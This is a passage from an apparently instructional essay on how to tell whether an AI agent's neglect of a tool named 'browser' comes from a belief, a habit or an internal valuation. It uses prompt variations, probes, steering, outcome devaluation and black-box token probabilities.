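The agent might still neglect "browser" because of a belief about it or a fixed habit. To find out, the team adds one statement at a time to the prompt and records the reading and the choice. Gilg and colleagues similarly told their models to love or hate cheese.

| Added to the prompt | Change in the reading for "browser" | Share of tasks on which the agent chose "browser" |
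|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 23% |
| Each "fetch" costs the user five cents, and "browser" is free | +1.4 standard deviations | 71% |
| The same prices, but an employer pays and the user doesn't care about cost | +0.2 | 28% |
| Both tools worked on all of their last 500 calls | +0.1 | 26% |
| A developer rewrote "browser" in another programming language | 0.0 | 24% |

The prices are the same in two of the rows, but the reading changes only when price matters to the user, so it tracks how good an option the tool is, not just its price. A belief that browsers are unreliable should have weakened when the agent saw the record of 500 successful calls, but it didn't.

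A fixed habit is also unlikely. Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by making an action's outcome worthless, a method called outcome devaluation, which Schulz and Scheuber describe. Someone acting towards a goal then stops, while someone acting from habit carries on. The invented agent largely stopped using "fetch" once it became the worse option.

A sceptic can reply that any competent model would choose the free tool after reading about the prices, whether or not it had already valued "browser" poorly. The text gave the model a reason to choose that tool, and the probe may be responding to the text. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, describe a stricter test. They used steering to attach a positive or negative state to one of two meaningless "zones", switched the steering off, and let the model choose between them. Steering shifted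 the choice in the expected direction in seven open-weight models, even when all the visible text was identical and only the stored activations from earlier tokens differed. The team could run a similar test by steering the agent while it reads a neutral line about "browser", switching the steering off, and then offering the choice.

Even without that extra test, the team has good evidence for an evaluative state. The agent represents a tool named "browser" as a poor option, and this representation affects which tool it calls. The evidence doesn't show whether the agent feels anything. The team should repeat the main tests under different role instructions before attributing the valuation to the model rather than the role.

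### Two different endings

Suppose that clearing the memory had raised the agent's use of "browser" to 98 of 200 tasks (49%, interval 42% to 56%), with every earlier result unchanged. The cause would then be the memory's line about the timeouts, which reaches the model as part of its prompt. The agent would have avoided whichever tool was named "browser" because the line used that name. The team would delete the line and end the investigation, without needing to find out what belief, if any, the line had produced.

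A team that skipped the prompt tests could easily have trained a probe, found a vector that moved the choice in both directions, and wrongly reported that the agent dislikes the browser. Steering can work whether or not the steered state caused the original behaviour. This is the main reason for running the prompt tests first, and they also take much less work.

In another version of the case, the memory result is the original one but the revaluation test comes out differently. The prices don't change the probe's reading, while the record of 500 successful calls raises it by 1.3 standard deviations and raises the agent's use of "browser" to 47%. The state is just as real as before, because the probe still reads it on new names and steering it still changes the agent's choice. But its content is now something like "this tool is likely to fail", which is a belief rather than a dislike. The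 remedy also changes, because the developer can put the tool's record in the prompt.

Only the revaluation test distinguishes this ending from the original one. The probe and steering results are the same in both, so a team that stopped after steering would know it had found a cause but not what the cause represents.

### With access to outputs only

Many agents run on models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. With such an agent, the team could still swap the tools' names, equalise their entries, clear the agent's memory, offer one tool at a time and vary the prices. It couldn't use the probe or steering, or take the internal readings in the revaluation test.

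According to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), commercial interfaces commonly expose the probabilities of output tokens but not the activations. If these probabilities include the tool's name, the team could compare them directly between the two prompts on each task and see small shifts without much sampling. Counting calls instead takes about 1,200 runs in each condition for the usual 80% chance of detecting a change from 23% to 28%. Using the probabilities makes the measurement of behaviour more precise, but it doesn't measure the model's internal representations.

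*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of input-output tests can't separate hypotheses that behave alike on those tests, and that activations can help if the internal computations differ. Suppose that $V$ is a low valuation of "browser" and $H$ is a pair of learned habits: write "fetch" by default, but write the cheaper tool's name when the user cares about cost. After seeing data $D$, the odds between them are

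$$\frac{\Pr(V\mid D)}{\Pr(H\mid D)}=\frac{\Pr(D\mid V)}{\Pr(D\mid H)}\times\frac{\Pr(V)}{\Pr(H)}.$$

Both hypotheses predict every output in this case equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1. An investigator who began with even odds still has even odds after thousands of runs. If the steering result had a probability of 0.8 under $V$ and 0.2 under $H$, that single result would move the odds to 4 to 1 in favor of $V$.

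More varied output tests help. The team could tell the agent that "fetch" leaks the user's location, or that "browser" uses less electricity. Each time the agent responded sensibly, a defender of $H$ would have to add another habit to the list, and a long list of special habits is less plausible than one valuation. But this argument relies on simplicity, not on observing the state.

Output tests could also miss an agent's reluctance to use a tool. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering often revealed substantial bias in a model's predictions where input-output tests had shown little. Similarly, an agent that uses both tools equally under strict instructions could still value one less.

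Running the probe and steering tests on a similar open model would give only an analogy, since the same steering method can work in one model and fail in another. Without access to the activations, the team can report that the agent consistently passes over a tool named "browser", that neither the tool list nor the memory explains this, and that its choices respond to cost but not to evidence of reliability. This is good evidence of stable behaviour, and one plausible explanation is that the agent assigns the tool a low value.
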